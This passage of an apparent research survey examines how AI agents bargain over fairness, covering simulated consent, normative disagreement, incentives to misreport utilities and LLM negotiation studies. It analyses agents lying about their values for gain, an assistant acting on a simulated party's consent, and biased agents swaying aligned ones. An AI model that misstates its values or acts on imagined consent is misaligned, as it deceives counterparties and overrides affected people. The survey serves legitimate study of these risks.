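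This shows that a prompt can change how a model reasons and how much effort it uses, but it is much weaker evidence that the simulated agreements are accurate. The researchers set the correct answers themselves by asking which action would benefit everyone, and the bargaining prompt told the models to look for that action. Nobody asked people in Chloe's position whether they would consent. The stories also avoid close calls, since each pairs large benefits with small harms or small benefits with large harms. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, to help write the stories about AI agents.

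In the flower story, Hank's neighbour would probably accept a plastic flower in return for a share of the $1 million. But the question is only whether Hank may replace the flower, and nothing makes him share the money afterwards. An agent that acts on a hypothetical deal therefore has to carry out all of it, including any compensation.

### Which compromise do people prefer?

A simulation also needs a way to choose among the deals that everyone would accept. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to compare compromises chosen by the sum of utilities with compromises chosen by the Nash product. Participants imagined that a health department was considering three proposals, each of which would affect three equally large groups. For example, the proposals might cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

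| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

The second proposal has the highest sum and the third has the highest product. Participants chose the "best compromise" in 18 such cases, each about cost, waiting time, travel time or years of life. Some saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart in which the largest area marked the highest sum, a three-dimensional chart in which the largest volume marked the highest product, or both. As a check, Moore and colleagues included cases in which the same proposal had both the highest sum and the highest product.

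They gave the same task to language models, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of the charts. These were the results for people and for GPT-4:

| Aid | People: chose the product's proposal | People: chose the sum's proposal | People: chose the proposal favoured by both | GPT-4: chose the product's proposal | GPT-4: chose the proposal favoured by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
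| None | 54% | 17% | 42% | 88% | 40% |
| Sum | 76% | 12% | 73% | 83% | 45% |
| Product | 67% | 18% | 64% | 93% | 65% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% | 90% | 45% |

People preferred the proposal selected by the product by at least three to one, even when their chart illustrated the sum. But when they saw only numbers, they chose the proposal selected by both methods just 42% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The participants were all adults in the United States who had passed a qualifying test on reading charts, which only 646 of the 3,239 people who took it passed.

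The results are good evidence that people dislike a compromise that leaves one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence for multiplication in particular. Participants preferred the product to a rule that helps the worst-off group most, and to sums with a penalty for inequality whenever the two disagreed. But at two of the tested penalty sizes, the penalised sum chose the same proposals as the product in every case, so the study can't distinguish between them. The words "best compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for an even split.

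When the largest sum and the largest product favoured different proposals, GPT-4 never chose the one with the largest sum. When both favoured the same proposal, it did clearly better than chance only after reading how to calculate the product. Claude 3 showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could usually find the largest sum or product when asked directly, so Moore and colleagues conclude that it could do the calculations but couldn't identify when to use them. In a second set of cases, with more varied numbers, GPT-4 beat chance with every aid. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the result is a reason not to infer a model's method from cases in which it happens to match people's choices.

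### A simulated party has consented to nothing

If the assistant had reached Chloe, she could have refused, asked for something in return, or mentioned that the archive also held letters from her doctor. A simulation gives her none of these chances. At best it is evidence of what she would have said, and it can't give the assistant the permission that her consent would have.

Supporters reply that simulation is a substitute for use when real negotiation isn't feasible. Levine and colleagues keep real bargaining among their methods, particularly for new situations that involve many people and need a definite agreement. They also want agents to go back to people for more information when circumstances change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that AI systems with power over people should follow standards that are legitimate as well as fair, and they call for institutions in which people can actually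 negotiate those standards.

This reply is convincing for the unconscious patient, because B has to act before anyone can ask. It gives less support to simulating a permanent rule for c, since the hospitals have time to negotiate one. An agent can also report what it did and let the absent person challenge it, although Chloe's objection would come too late to keep her archive private.

Some absent parties, such as animals and people not yet born, can never say what they would agree to. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that a contractualist theory can't easily explain many ordinary moral judgements about them. They have nothing to offer or withhold, so a realistic simulation of bargaining would give them nothing, as Gauthier's theory did. A designer can include them in the simulation anyway, but then has to invent their bargaining position.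 *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), the theorists' response to 27 commentaries including Lloyd's, credits the critics with clarifying the theory's limitations and uses their points to revise it.

### The simulator's own values

An agent that simulates the other side may imagine someone too much like itself. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, review evidence that human negotiators overestimate how fair their own positions are and how much others will agree with them. Negotiators misunderstand each other's perspectives even after talking. An agent may therefore simulate an agreement that the other party would reject.

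The hospital agents could make this mistake without trying to cheat. If A wrongly assumes that B benefits most from the first few shared records and models B's utility as 2√c, A's simulation gives a Nash solution of c = 0.447. If B also underestimates how much A minds losing privacy and models A's utility as 1 − c⁴, B's simulation gives c = 0.669. Each agent would believe it was following a fair agreement, but the two agreements would differ from each other and from the true Nash solution of c = 0.577.

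Levine and colleagues suggest either modelling each bargainer in more detail or holding a debate in which a separate AI represents each stakeholder and a human committee accepts or rejects the result. The committee is the more important safeguard, because if copies of one model represent every stakeholder, they may all be wrong in the same way about what people want.

### Ideal bargainers still need weights

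Describing the bargainers as rational and fully informed doesn't determine what they would agree to. *Bounded Morality* (2026) represents contractualism by the welfare of the worst-off individual, whereas Levine and colleagues use the Nash product. For the hospital agents, the first gives c = 0.414, the same as equal gains, and the second gives 0.577. The Nash figure rises to 0.768 if the simulation starts from B's separate service, worth 1, and to 0.816 if it starts from B's threat to flood A's servers. A designer could present any of these as what rational agents would have agreed to. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of coercion, which rules out the threat. But they measure each party's gain against its best outside option, so B's separate service still gets it better terms. Mullen and Bauman object that a full theory of morality would also ask whether the existing distribution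 of resources and power is just.

Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, describe a household agent that knows someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell another person, perhaps the smoker's partner. Each person can object only on their own behalf, and the agent acts on the strongest objection, however many weaker ones there are. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3 and the partner's freedom to make informed choices has a weight of 2, so the agent keeps the secret. Changing only the partner's weight, from 2 to 4, would make the agent tell.

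Setting these weights means comparing one person's concerns with another's, the same comparison that made the egalitarian solution and the plain sum so sensitive to units. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that in most real systems, designers will set the weights or infer them from context. They acknowledge that people who supply their own weights could exaggerate them to win, and that the link between an objection's weight and reasonable rejection is still informal.

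Supporters can accept that the formula is open to debate. Levine and colleagues say that much of their approach would survive a different definition of the ideal agreement. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, two of their co-authors, Gabriel and Franklin, suggest basing the ideal agreement on impartial deliberation. If the simulated parties ignored their own bargaining power, B's separate service and its threat would no longer affect c. They would still have to choose between 0.414 and 0.577. The survey by Moore and colleagues gives some reason to prefer 0.577, but its participants were judging proposals for other people and had nothing to lose.

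## What happens when agents disagree about fairness or hide their values

Suppose hospital agent A thinks the Nash solution is fair and proposes c = 0.577, while agent B thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is fair and proposes 0.618. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same two solutions to illustrate that agents can disagree about fairness even when all their payoffs are transparent. Each agent would lose only a little by accepting the other's proposal instead of its own (0.049 for A and 0.081 for B). But if each refuses terms it considers unfair, the service doesn't run and both get 0.

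Agents may all want to cooperate but hold different standards of what a fair agreement is, which Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement. When agents don't know each other's values, each can also gain by misstating its own.

### Agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues study games with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Some of these games are symmetric, meaning that for every possible pair of payoffs, the reverse pair is also possible. In symmetric games, every impartial standard selects a fair coin toss between the players' favourite outcomes. In asymmetric games, impartial standards can conflict, but they still rule out some outcomes. For example, if one equilibrium gives the players payoffs of 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no impartial standard selects the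 second.

The researchers trained agents with two algorithms. Under "learning with opponent-learning awareness" (LOLA), an agent adjusts its behaviour based partly on how the change will affect what the other agent learns. LOLA has no explicit standard of fairness. The other algorithm, a form of tit-for-tat, requires a formula for the pair's welfare. The agent learns one policy that maximises this welfare and another that minimises its partner's reward, and it switches to the second when it detects cheating.

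Two of the four test games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, have one obvious form of cooperation. The other two are asymmetric bargaining problems. In one, the players repeatedly choose between an outcome that gives one player 4 and the other 1, and an outcome that gives each player 2. The other is a coin game in which the players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together. Always doing so gives the largest total payoff but benefits one player more, so a more equal split requires sometimes letting the other player take a coin of its own.

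After training, the researchers paired agents from separate training runs. They scored each pair by the share of the possible gain in welfare that it achieved, using whichever welfare formula gave the higher score. Where cooperation had one obvious form, agents that had never met typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, pairs with the same standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different standards did much worse. These are the scores for tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining coin game:

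| One player's standard | Other player: largest total | Other player: total minus a penalty for inequality | Other player: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Total minus a penalty for inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the coin game, agents mistook some of their partner's fair-minded moves for cheating and punished the partner. In the simpler bargaining game, neither agent saw cheating, but each kept playing the action that its own standard recommended, and both got nothing. LOLA agents failed there too, because different training runs had settled on different outcomes. A developer can therefore build an agent with a rigid idea of fairness without having chosen that idea.

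The scores of 0.12 and 0.92 come from the same two standards with the players' positions swapped. This is probably because the disagreement does harm only when each agent's standard favours that agent. If each agent's standard favours the other agent, both are content to give way. The hospital agents are in the harmful case, since A gets more under Nash and B gets more under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

### Agents that can change their standard

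Stastny and colleagues tested a remedy called a norm-adaptive policy, shown in the last row and column of the table. The agent has a set of acceptable welfare formulas and starts with one. If its partner appears to follow a different formula, the agent picks again at random from its set. It punishes only when it detects real cheating. With this policy, coordination in the simpler bargaining game failed only when the two agents' sets had no formula in common. In the coin game, the worst score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the agent that disliked inequality used this policy, and to 0.91 when the other agent did.

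A stubborn partner can exploit a flexible agent. If A accepts either 0.577 or 0.618 and B accepts only 0.618, they will settle on 0.618. Each developer would therefore want its own agent to be stubborn, but if both build stubborn agents, both get 0.

Stastny and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. If each agent's policy is the best reply to a partner that shares its standard, then when two agents with different standards meet, neither can get more than the other's standard would give it. A can get at most 0.618 and B at most 1.155, which is worse for the pair than either proposal. An agent that does better than this against unfamiliar partners must sometimes give way, which some partner could exploit.

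These were small networks that knew each other's rewards and chose from a list of standards written by the researchers. Later work has extended the problem to language models. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) tests cooperation between them in a variant of the board game Diplomacy. In a simplified version, two players border a neutral province that only one can have. Giving it to either player is an efficient equilibrium, so they have to negotiate who gets it.

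Agents might also avoid the disagreement by converging on an obvious answer. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) concludes that the Nash solution may be a good focal point, an option each party chooses because it expects the other to choose it. Language models may already have something like a focal point, since their early training uses much the same human writing. But *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites evidence that fairness in their bargaining comes from this early training, and that training a negotiating agent to maximise its own reward can destroy the balance between the two sides. A developer who trains a model to negotiate harder may therefore remove the standard of fairness it shared with other models.

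### Accepting unfair terms some of the time

In *Ultimatum Game*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) proposes a way to deal with a different standard of fairness without giving in to it. In the game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player who accepts any offer will get low ones, but one who refuses everything below $5 gets nothing from a partner who honestly thinks $4.99 is fair. His answer is to accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it.

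A thinks B should get 1.155, and B's demand would give B 1.236. A therefore accepts with a probability just under

1.155/1.236 = 0.934

| | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| B proposes 0.577 and A accepts | 0.667 | 1.155 |
| B demands 0.618 and A always accepts | 0.618 | 1.236 |
| B demands 0.618 and A accepts with probability 0.934 | 0.577 | 1.155 |
| B demands 0.618 and A always refuses | 0 | 0 |

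B does no better by demanding 0.618 than by proposing 0.577. If B demands 0.618 anyway because it sincerely thinks that is fair, there is a 6.6% chance that the service never runs. Compared with accepting outright, the rule lowers A's expected payoff by 0.041 and B's by 0.081. Larger disagreements lead to much larger losses. If B demanded 0.8, A would accept with a probability of about 0.72, and A's expected payoff would be only 0.26.

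Yudkowsky raises the ratio to the power 1.01 so that a larger demand is strictly worse for B. This lowers A's probability of accepting to 0.9335 and leaves B less than 0.001 worse off. A penalty this small deters B only if nearly every agent it meets follows the rule. If just over 1% of them accepted any terms, B would gain on average by demanding 0.618. Yudkowsky suggests that people may punish unfair offers more harshly for this reason. In one experiment, responders accepted $4 out of $10 79% of the time and $3 only 45% of the time, so a proposer who offered $3 could expect $3.15 on average, compared with $4.80 from an even split. Harsher punishment deters more exploitation but destroys more value when the disagreement is honest.

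Stuart Armstrong suggested a gentler rule in the comments on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky. Each party gets what the other thinks is fair for it, so A gets 0.618 and B gets 1.155, exactly the limit that Stastny and colleagues derived. The hospital agents could achieve this with c = 0.599 and a 3.6% chance of not running the service. That is better for A than Yudkowsky's rule and no worse for B. But B's payoff no longer depends on its own demand, so B could lower A's payoff without lowering its own. A commenter pointed out that a slightly spiteful agent would do so, whereas under Yudkowsky's rule it would always lose something by doing so.

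### When the offers keep coming

Both rules assume that a refusal is final. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post that applies Yudkowsky's rule to threats, noticed that a proposer can exploit a second chance. B could demand 0.618, which A accepts 93.4% of the time, and fall back on 0.577 whenever A refuses. On average, B would then get almost its full demand. A can prevent this by refusing all further offers, but it would also miss offers that B improved for honest reasons, such as discovering that its alternative was worse than it had thought.

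B must also know A's policy before choosing its demand. DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that advanced agents may have to commit while still uncertain about each other, and sees no strong reason to expect them to converge on the same fair demands. If B has already committed to demanding 0.618 because it expected A to give way, A's rule can no longer change B's demand.

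In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) look for gains that don't depend on agreeing what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. For example, two countries that would fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning it as the war would. Both would avoid the fighting without having to accept the other's claim.

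In the main example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own owner's favourite, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. With the proposed programs, assistants whose demands clash each list other outcomes they would accept, then choose one on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each side loses nothing by making its list long enough to guarantee both sides at least the lowest payoff they could get from any efficient outcome, which here is 1.

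By itself, this guarantee does not help the hospital agents, because c = 0 and c = 1 are both efficient and each gives one agent nothing. It becomes useful if they first agree that c must lie between their two proposals. The worst efficient payoffs are then 0.618 for A and 1.155 for B, the same as under Armstrong's rule.

The proof assumes that the programs can read each other's code exactly and that neither owner expects to be punished for offering to renegotiate. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, raises two further difficulties. If checking a commitment takes time, two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either sees what the other has done. Agents may also open with higher demands if a clash becomes less damaging, so a party might agree to the extra step only if it has evidence that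 the other side hasn't raised its demands in response.

### Why hidden values prevent good agreements

A's calculation also assumed A knew that B would get 0 without a deal, but only B knows how good its separate service is. Suppose B could get 1 from that service and A still thought c = 0.577 was fair. To keep B's average payoff at or below 1.155, A would have to cut its probability of accepting from 0.934 to 0.655, which would reduce A's expected utility to 0.405.

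Yudkowsky devised his rule in response to a proof by Armstrong that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give agents no reason to lie about their utilities. The best-known result of this kind in economics is the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem of 1983. It concerns a seller who owns an item and a buyer who may want it. Each knows only its own value for the item, and either value might be the higher. The theorem shows that no procedure can do all of the following:

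- Trade takes place whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and only then.
- Both parties take part voluntarily.
- Nobody outside has to put in money.

The theorem covers every procedure because it assumes that each party will lie whenever lying benefits it. Suppose the seller values the item at 0.4 and the buyer values it at 0.7. If the buyer pays the value the seller reports, and the seller receives the value the buyer reports, neither can improve its own price by lying. Both will therefore be honest, and they will trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. But the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.7, so somebody else has to supply the other 0.3. No other scheme that produces all of these trades can avoid a subsidy altogether.

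Some worthwhile trades fail when a seller doesn't know how much a buyer values an item. *Bargaining among partners* (Loertscher and Marx, 2024) describes a seller who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and knows only that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A seller who values the item at 0.4 does best by asking 0.7. At that price, the seller loses every buyer whose value is between 0.4 and 0.7, half of those with whom it could have made a worthwhile trade.

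Loertscher and Marx also show that if the buyer's value always exceeds the seller's by a wide enough margin, bargaining is efficient however the parties share power. If the possible values overlap, efficiency requires equal bargaining power, and it is typically possible when each party already owns a suitable share of the item. Secrecy about values should therefore matter least for a joint service that is clearly worth running and most for one that is only just worthwhile. The hospital agents have the same reason to lie, although the theorem doesn't apply to them directly because they can't pay each other.

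### What the hospital agents gain by lying

If A claims a disagreement utility of a and B claims b, the Nash solution is

c = (b + √(b² + 12(1 − a)))/6

provided that some value of c gives each agent at least what it claims. Both agents would really get 0 without a deal:

| A claims | B claims | c | A's true utility | B's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.577 | 0.667 | 1.155 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.768 | 0.411 | 1.535 |
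| 0.5 | 0 | 0.408 | 0.833 | 0.816 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.608 | 0.631 | 1.215 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | No agreement | 0 | 0 |

As with false claims of vulnerability, each agent gains by lying if the other is honest, and two moderate lies largely cancel out. In the last row, however, A's claim requires c to be at most 0.707 and B's requires it to be at least 0.75, so a mediator that believed both would conclude that no deal was possible. Each agent does best with the largest claim that still leaves room for agreement, but it has to guess that limit.

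Agents can also misreport what they want. If A reports its utility as 1 − c instead of 1 − c², the Nash solution falls to c = 0.5 and A's true utility rises from 0.667 to 0.75. A would gain nothing by misreporting only the units of its utility.

### Reading an agent's code or values

The most direct remedy is to let the parties inspect each other. Programs that read each other's code can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, for example by cooperating only with exact copies of themselves.

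Inspection doesn't settle who should give way. In the meeting example, an assistant's program might demand its owner's favourite slot but yield to any program that always insists on the other slot. If each owner expects the other to submit this yielding program, each will submit one that always insists on their own favourite, and the owners will never meet, even if the programs can read each other perfectly.

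Today's agents are also much harder to read than short programs. A language model's preferences are spread across billions of numbers, and its owner could show an inspector one model and deploy another. An agent can also lose by being open when the other is not. If A proves that its disagreement utility is 0 and B claims without proof that its own is 1, A ends up with 0.411.

A weaker form of inspection may be more practical. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify only after the event. An auditor might check such a commitment against the hospital's record logs without reading the agent's code. But they find that even deciding whether a safe improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings.

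### Commitments stated as values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents based on language models could tell each other their values instead of revealing their code or utility functions. A value covers many situations that a contract would not mention. If B commits to the principle that danger to a patient, but not convenience, can justify passing on a record, A can predict what B will do in a new kind of emergency. The agents can also look for arrangements that serve both sets of values, which is difficult if each knows only how the other ranks the current proposals.

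B can state the principle without holding it. Edelman and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to assess a negotiator's integrity and how to prove that such commitments lead to cooperation. They also warn that values written as ordinary text leave a lot to interpretation, as the word "emergency" did in the agents' rules. They would give values a more definite structure, partly by recording why each one matters. This should make a broken commitment easier to recognise, but it doesn't stop an agent from making a false one. A also couldn't learn from B's principle how much B's separate service is worth, and c depends on that number.

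### Protocols that reward honest reports

A negotiation protocol can also remove the reason to lie. The hospital agents could toss a coin and let the winner choose c. A would choose 0 and B would choose 1, and neither could gain by misrepresenting anything. But on average, A would get a quarter less than under the Nash solution, and B about an eighth less.

If the parties can pay each other, a protocol can do better. In the model used by Loertscher and Marx, a mediator asks each party for its value, then decides whether they trade and sets the payments so that each party always does best by reporting honestly. When both values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and the mediator weighs the parties equally, the best such protocol lets them trade only if the buyer values the item at least 0.25 more than the seller does. It needs no subsidy and captures about 84% of the possible gains,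 because the trades it blocks are the least valuable.

The mediator must then refuse some trades it knows would benefit both sides. If the parties can make a private deal after it refuses, they may lose their reason to report honestly. The protocol also assumes that everyone knows how likely each possible value is. That may be reasonable for a market with a long record of sales, but a newly deployed agent has no such record, and trials before deployment can only provide an estimate of how much it would gain by misreporting.

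## How present AI agents bargain over values and rules

Bargaining theory assumes that agents know what they want and choose their best move. Language models learn from human writing and are then rewarded for helpful, agreeable answers, so they may bargain quite differently. Researchers have run more than 200,000 negotiations between language models, mostly with models that are one to two years old.

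### Leverage described in words

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tested whether models use a strong bargaining position. A buyer and a seller negotiate over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller will accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer can pay no more than $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides 100 times: GPT-4o mini (July 2024), GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini (all three April 2025). In the basic version, people typically settled at $230,000, which is the Nash solution if each side's limit is its disagreement point. The models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500.

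The researchers then changed the prompts to make one side strong or weak. A strong seller has plenty of interest and no hurry, while a weak one faces a recession and wants to sell "come what may". A strong buyer has similar houses to choose from, while a weak one has small children and no other house in view. These were the median prices, in thousands of dollars:

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
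|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

If leverage helped, strong sellers would get higher prices than weak ones, and strong buyers would pay less than weak ones. Only GPT-4.1 mini's buyers fit that pattern. With o4-mini, both differences were reversed, and its buyers made their sharpest concessions when they alone had the advantage. GPT-4.1 nano was a partial exception, because its buyers conceded much faster when weak than when strong if the prompts left out the details of the house.

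These models clearly failed to act on what the prompts told them, but the experiment is a poor test of bargaining theory. Strong and weak sellers had the same limit of $225,000, and nobody was penalized for delay. With those payoffs, the Nash price is $230,000 in every scenario. Similarly, telling hospital agent B that it was in a strong position without changing its utilities would leave c at 0.577. The buyers' prompts also gave $225,000 as a target, which may be why so many deals closed there. The human data cover only the basic version, so nobody knows whether people would have used the same leverage better.

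### When one agent is more capable

In those tests, a model always faced a copy of itself. Agents with different owners will often run on different models, and the evidence on negotiations between different models is more consistent. In December, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported that Yale had compared five leading models, but didn't name them. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same study. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, in versions from the first half of 2025.

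Each of the five models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. Each side had a secret price limit, and a deal could benefit both sides for only 400 of the products. The agents had up to ten rounds and made binding offers with a separate command, so the researchers could tell offers from other remarks.

The most successful model opened far above its cost and then lowered its price in measured steps. It got the largest share of the gains and reached agreement most often. The most accommodating model did worst on both measures as a buyer. Weaker models did well only when the buyer's and seller's limits were far apart, while stronger ones took a similar share on cheap and expensive products.

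In the example from Loertscher and Marx, a demanding seller with a single offer lost deals, but a seller with ten rounds can charge keen buyers a high price and still lower it for reluctant ones. A buyer who expected the price to fall would wait, though, so the strategy might do less well against better opponents. The prompts also advised every agent to open aggressively and concede gradually, so the winner may simply have been the agent that followed this advice best.

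Smaller differences in skill can matter too. In retail negotiations described in the Stanford HAI article *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have with an equally capable one. On a $230,000 house, that would be $4,600, nearly half of the $10,000 the two sides had to divide. Plain mistakes can cost more, as when one agent with a $500 budget for an iPhone agreed to pay $900.

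A better model also seems to improve negotiation more than better instructions do. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), staff in six offices sent Claude agents to trade books for them. The researchers then repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected how well the agents negotiated more than the instructions did. But the agents' poor knowledge of their owners limited the markets most. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

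Instructions can still help. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which people wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. The success of warm agents need not contradict the Yale result, since an agent can be friendly and still concede very little.

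*PieArena* (2026) compared language-model agents with 167 human sessions at an elite business school and found that frontier models negotiated at the level of MBA students. This contradicts an earlier conclusion by Shah and colleagues that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models. They tested four small models from one company, which is too few to support that claim.

### Training a model to settle conflicts of value

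Researchers who train agents to resolve conflicts between values can't score an outcome by how much money each side gains, as they could in a price negotiation, so they need another way to define a good outcome. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) used another language model as a judge.

They generated 1,100 dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator, or what to do about a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas. They also wrote 25 pairs of opposed personas. In one pair, for instance, one persona wants to minimise cost and the other wants to maximise quality. The model was Qwen3-14B, from April 2025, and the training worked like this:

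1. The model takes one persona and a frozen copy of it takes the other. They discuss a dilemma for up to seven turns.
2. After each turn, GPT-4o mini decides whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
3. If they have, the model writes up the plan and GPT-4o mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they never agree, the score is 0.
4. The model has eight attempts at each dilemma. Training makes it more likely to talk as it did in the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

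The score measures "collective agency", meaning how far the plan increases people's knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality.

During training, the share of test negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The worst score among attempts at the same dilemma rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the best score had reached about 5 by the middle of training, so the model mainly learned to avoid bad outcomes. A different judge, GPT-5.2, compared the written plans in pairs. When the models generated text with some randomness, it rated the trained model's plan above the original model's in 63% of the comparisons it decided consistently.

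A second model, trained on the same objective but without negotiation, resolved conflicts less well than the original. The judge preferred its plans only 42% of the time. Teaching an agent good values without negotiation may therefore make it worse at dealing with an agent that disagrees.

#### Good compromise or mere agreement?

Any agreement earns at least as much reward as refusing. If a dull compromise scores 3 and an excellent one scores 5, the model gains more by turning a failure into a dull compromise than by turning a dull compromise into an excellent one. Failures were also common enough to matter. If 9% of attempts fail independently, about half of all groups of eight contain at least one.

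This would be a bad lesson for the hospital agents. If A could get 0.5 without a deal, it should refuse c = 0.9, which gives it only 0.19. But an agent that earns nothing whenever talks fail will learn to accept such deals. The personas in the dilemmas have no such fallback, so the model never encounters a case in which refusing is right.

Bergemann and colleagues first trained versions of Qwen3 on transcripts of successful bargaining, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but lost some of the gains. The researchers traced this loss to a reward that did not distinguish sensible refusals from foolish acceptances. They could detect the loss because they measured the gains in money, but a judge of "collective agency" might miss a similar one.

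One of the published examples suggests that it does. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. One persona wants to protect the client's confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model's plan is to guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, which, according to its output, "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". But if the client refuses, the therapist stays silent and the prisoner stays in prison, which gives the first persona everything it wanted and the second nothing. The judge preferred this plan to the original model's, which it criticised for promising too much about exoneration, although the trained model's plan makes the same promise.

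The two personas also had more in common than most bargainers do. Both were prompted to increase collective agency and consider the other's aims, so they partly shared a goal. Their exchange was therefore closer to merging values than to a negotiation between agents with different owners. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise, and they propose measuring how well a plan satisfies each side. Without that measurement, the results are better evidence that training produces agreement than that it produces good compromise.

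### An aligned agent facing a biased one

Both sides in that training were trying to agree on something defensible. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) examines what happens when one side is not trying to do so. Two agents debated for three rounds how to divide scarce hospital resources, including three intensive-care beds and two ventilators, among eight patients. One agent could consult texts on an ethical theory. The other was either neutral or had instructions to put patients last because of their age, race, sex or social position. The researchers ran 600 debates with Llama 3.3 (December 2024) and Qwen 2.5 (September 2024).

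Each agent submitted its own final plan. One measure was the share of needs met for whichever patient did worst. For five of the six theories, the averages were these:

| Theory given to the aligned agent | Aligned agent, facing the neutral one | Aligned agent, facing the biased one | Neutral agent | Biased agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off (Rawls) | 0.668 | 0.593 | 0.371 | 0.061 |
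| Equality | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.573 | 0.283 |
| Priority to the disadvantaged | 0.743 | 0.711 | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.615 | 0.525 | 0.185 |
| Largest total benefit | 0.504 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.233 |

The aligned agent's plan was always worse for the worst-off patient when its opponent was biased. The drop was modest, from 4% to 13%, but it shows that a biased agent can influence an aligned one. The aligned agent also influenced the biased one, whose score ranged from 0.061 to 0.503 depending on which theory its opponent used, even though its own instructions were of the same kind throughout.

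The scores don't establish Chaki and colleagues' conclusion that fairness emerges from the debate and that the joint outcome can be fairer than either agent's own plan. A hospital needs one plan, but the debates produced two, often very different, with no rule for choosing between them. The measure is also lenient. A need counts as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, so an agent could raise its score by giving every patient a single hour of nursing.

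The table shows that an agent may bargain for values noticeably different from the ones its owner gives it. The agent that read about helping the worst-off did less for them than the agent that read about priority for the disadvantaged. That second agent also produced a larger total benefit than the agent that read about the largest total benefit.

### Norms that coding agents made for themselves

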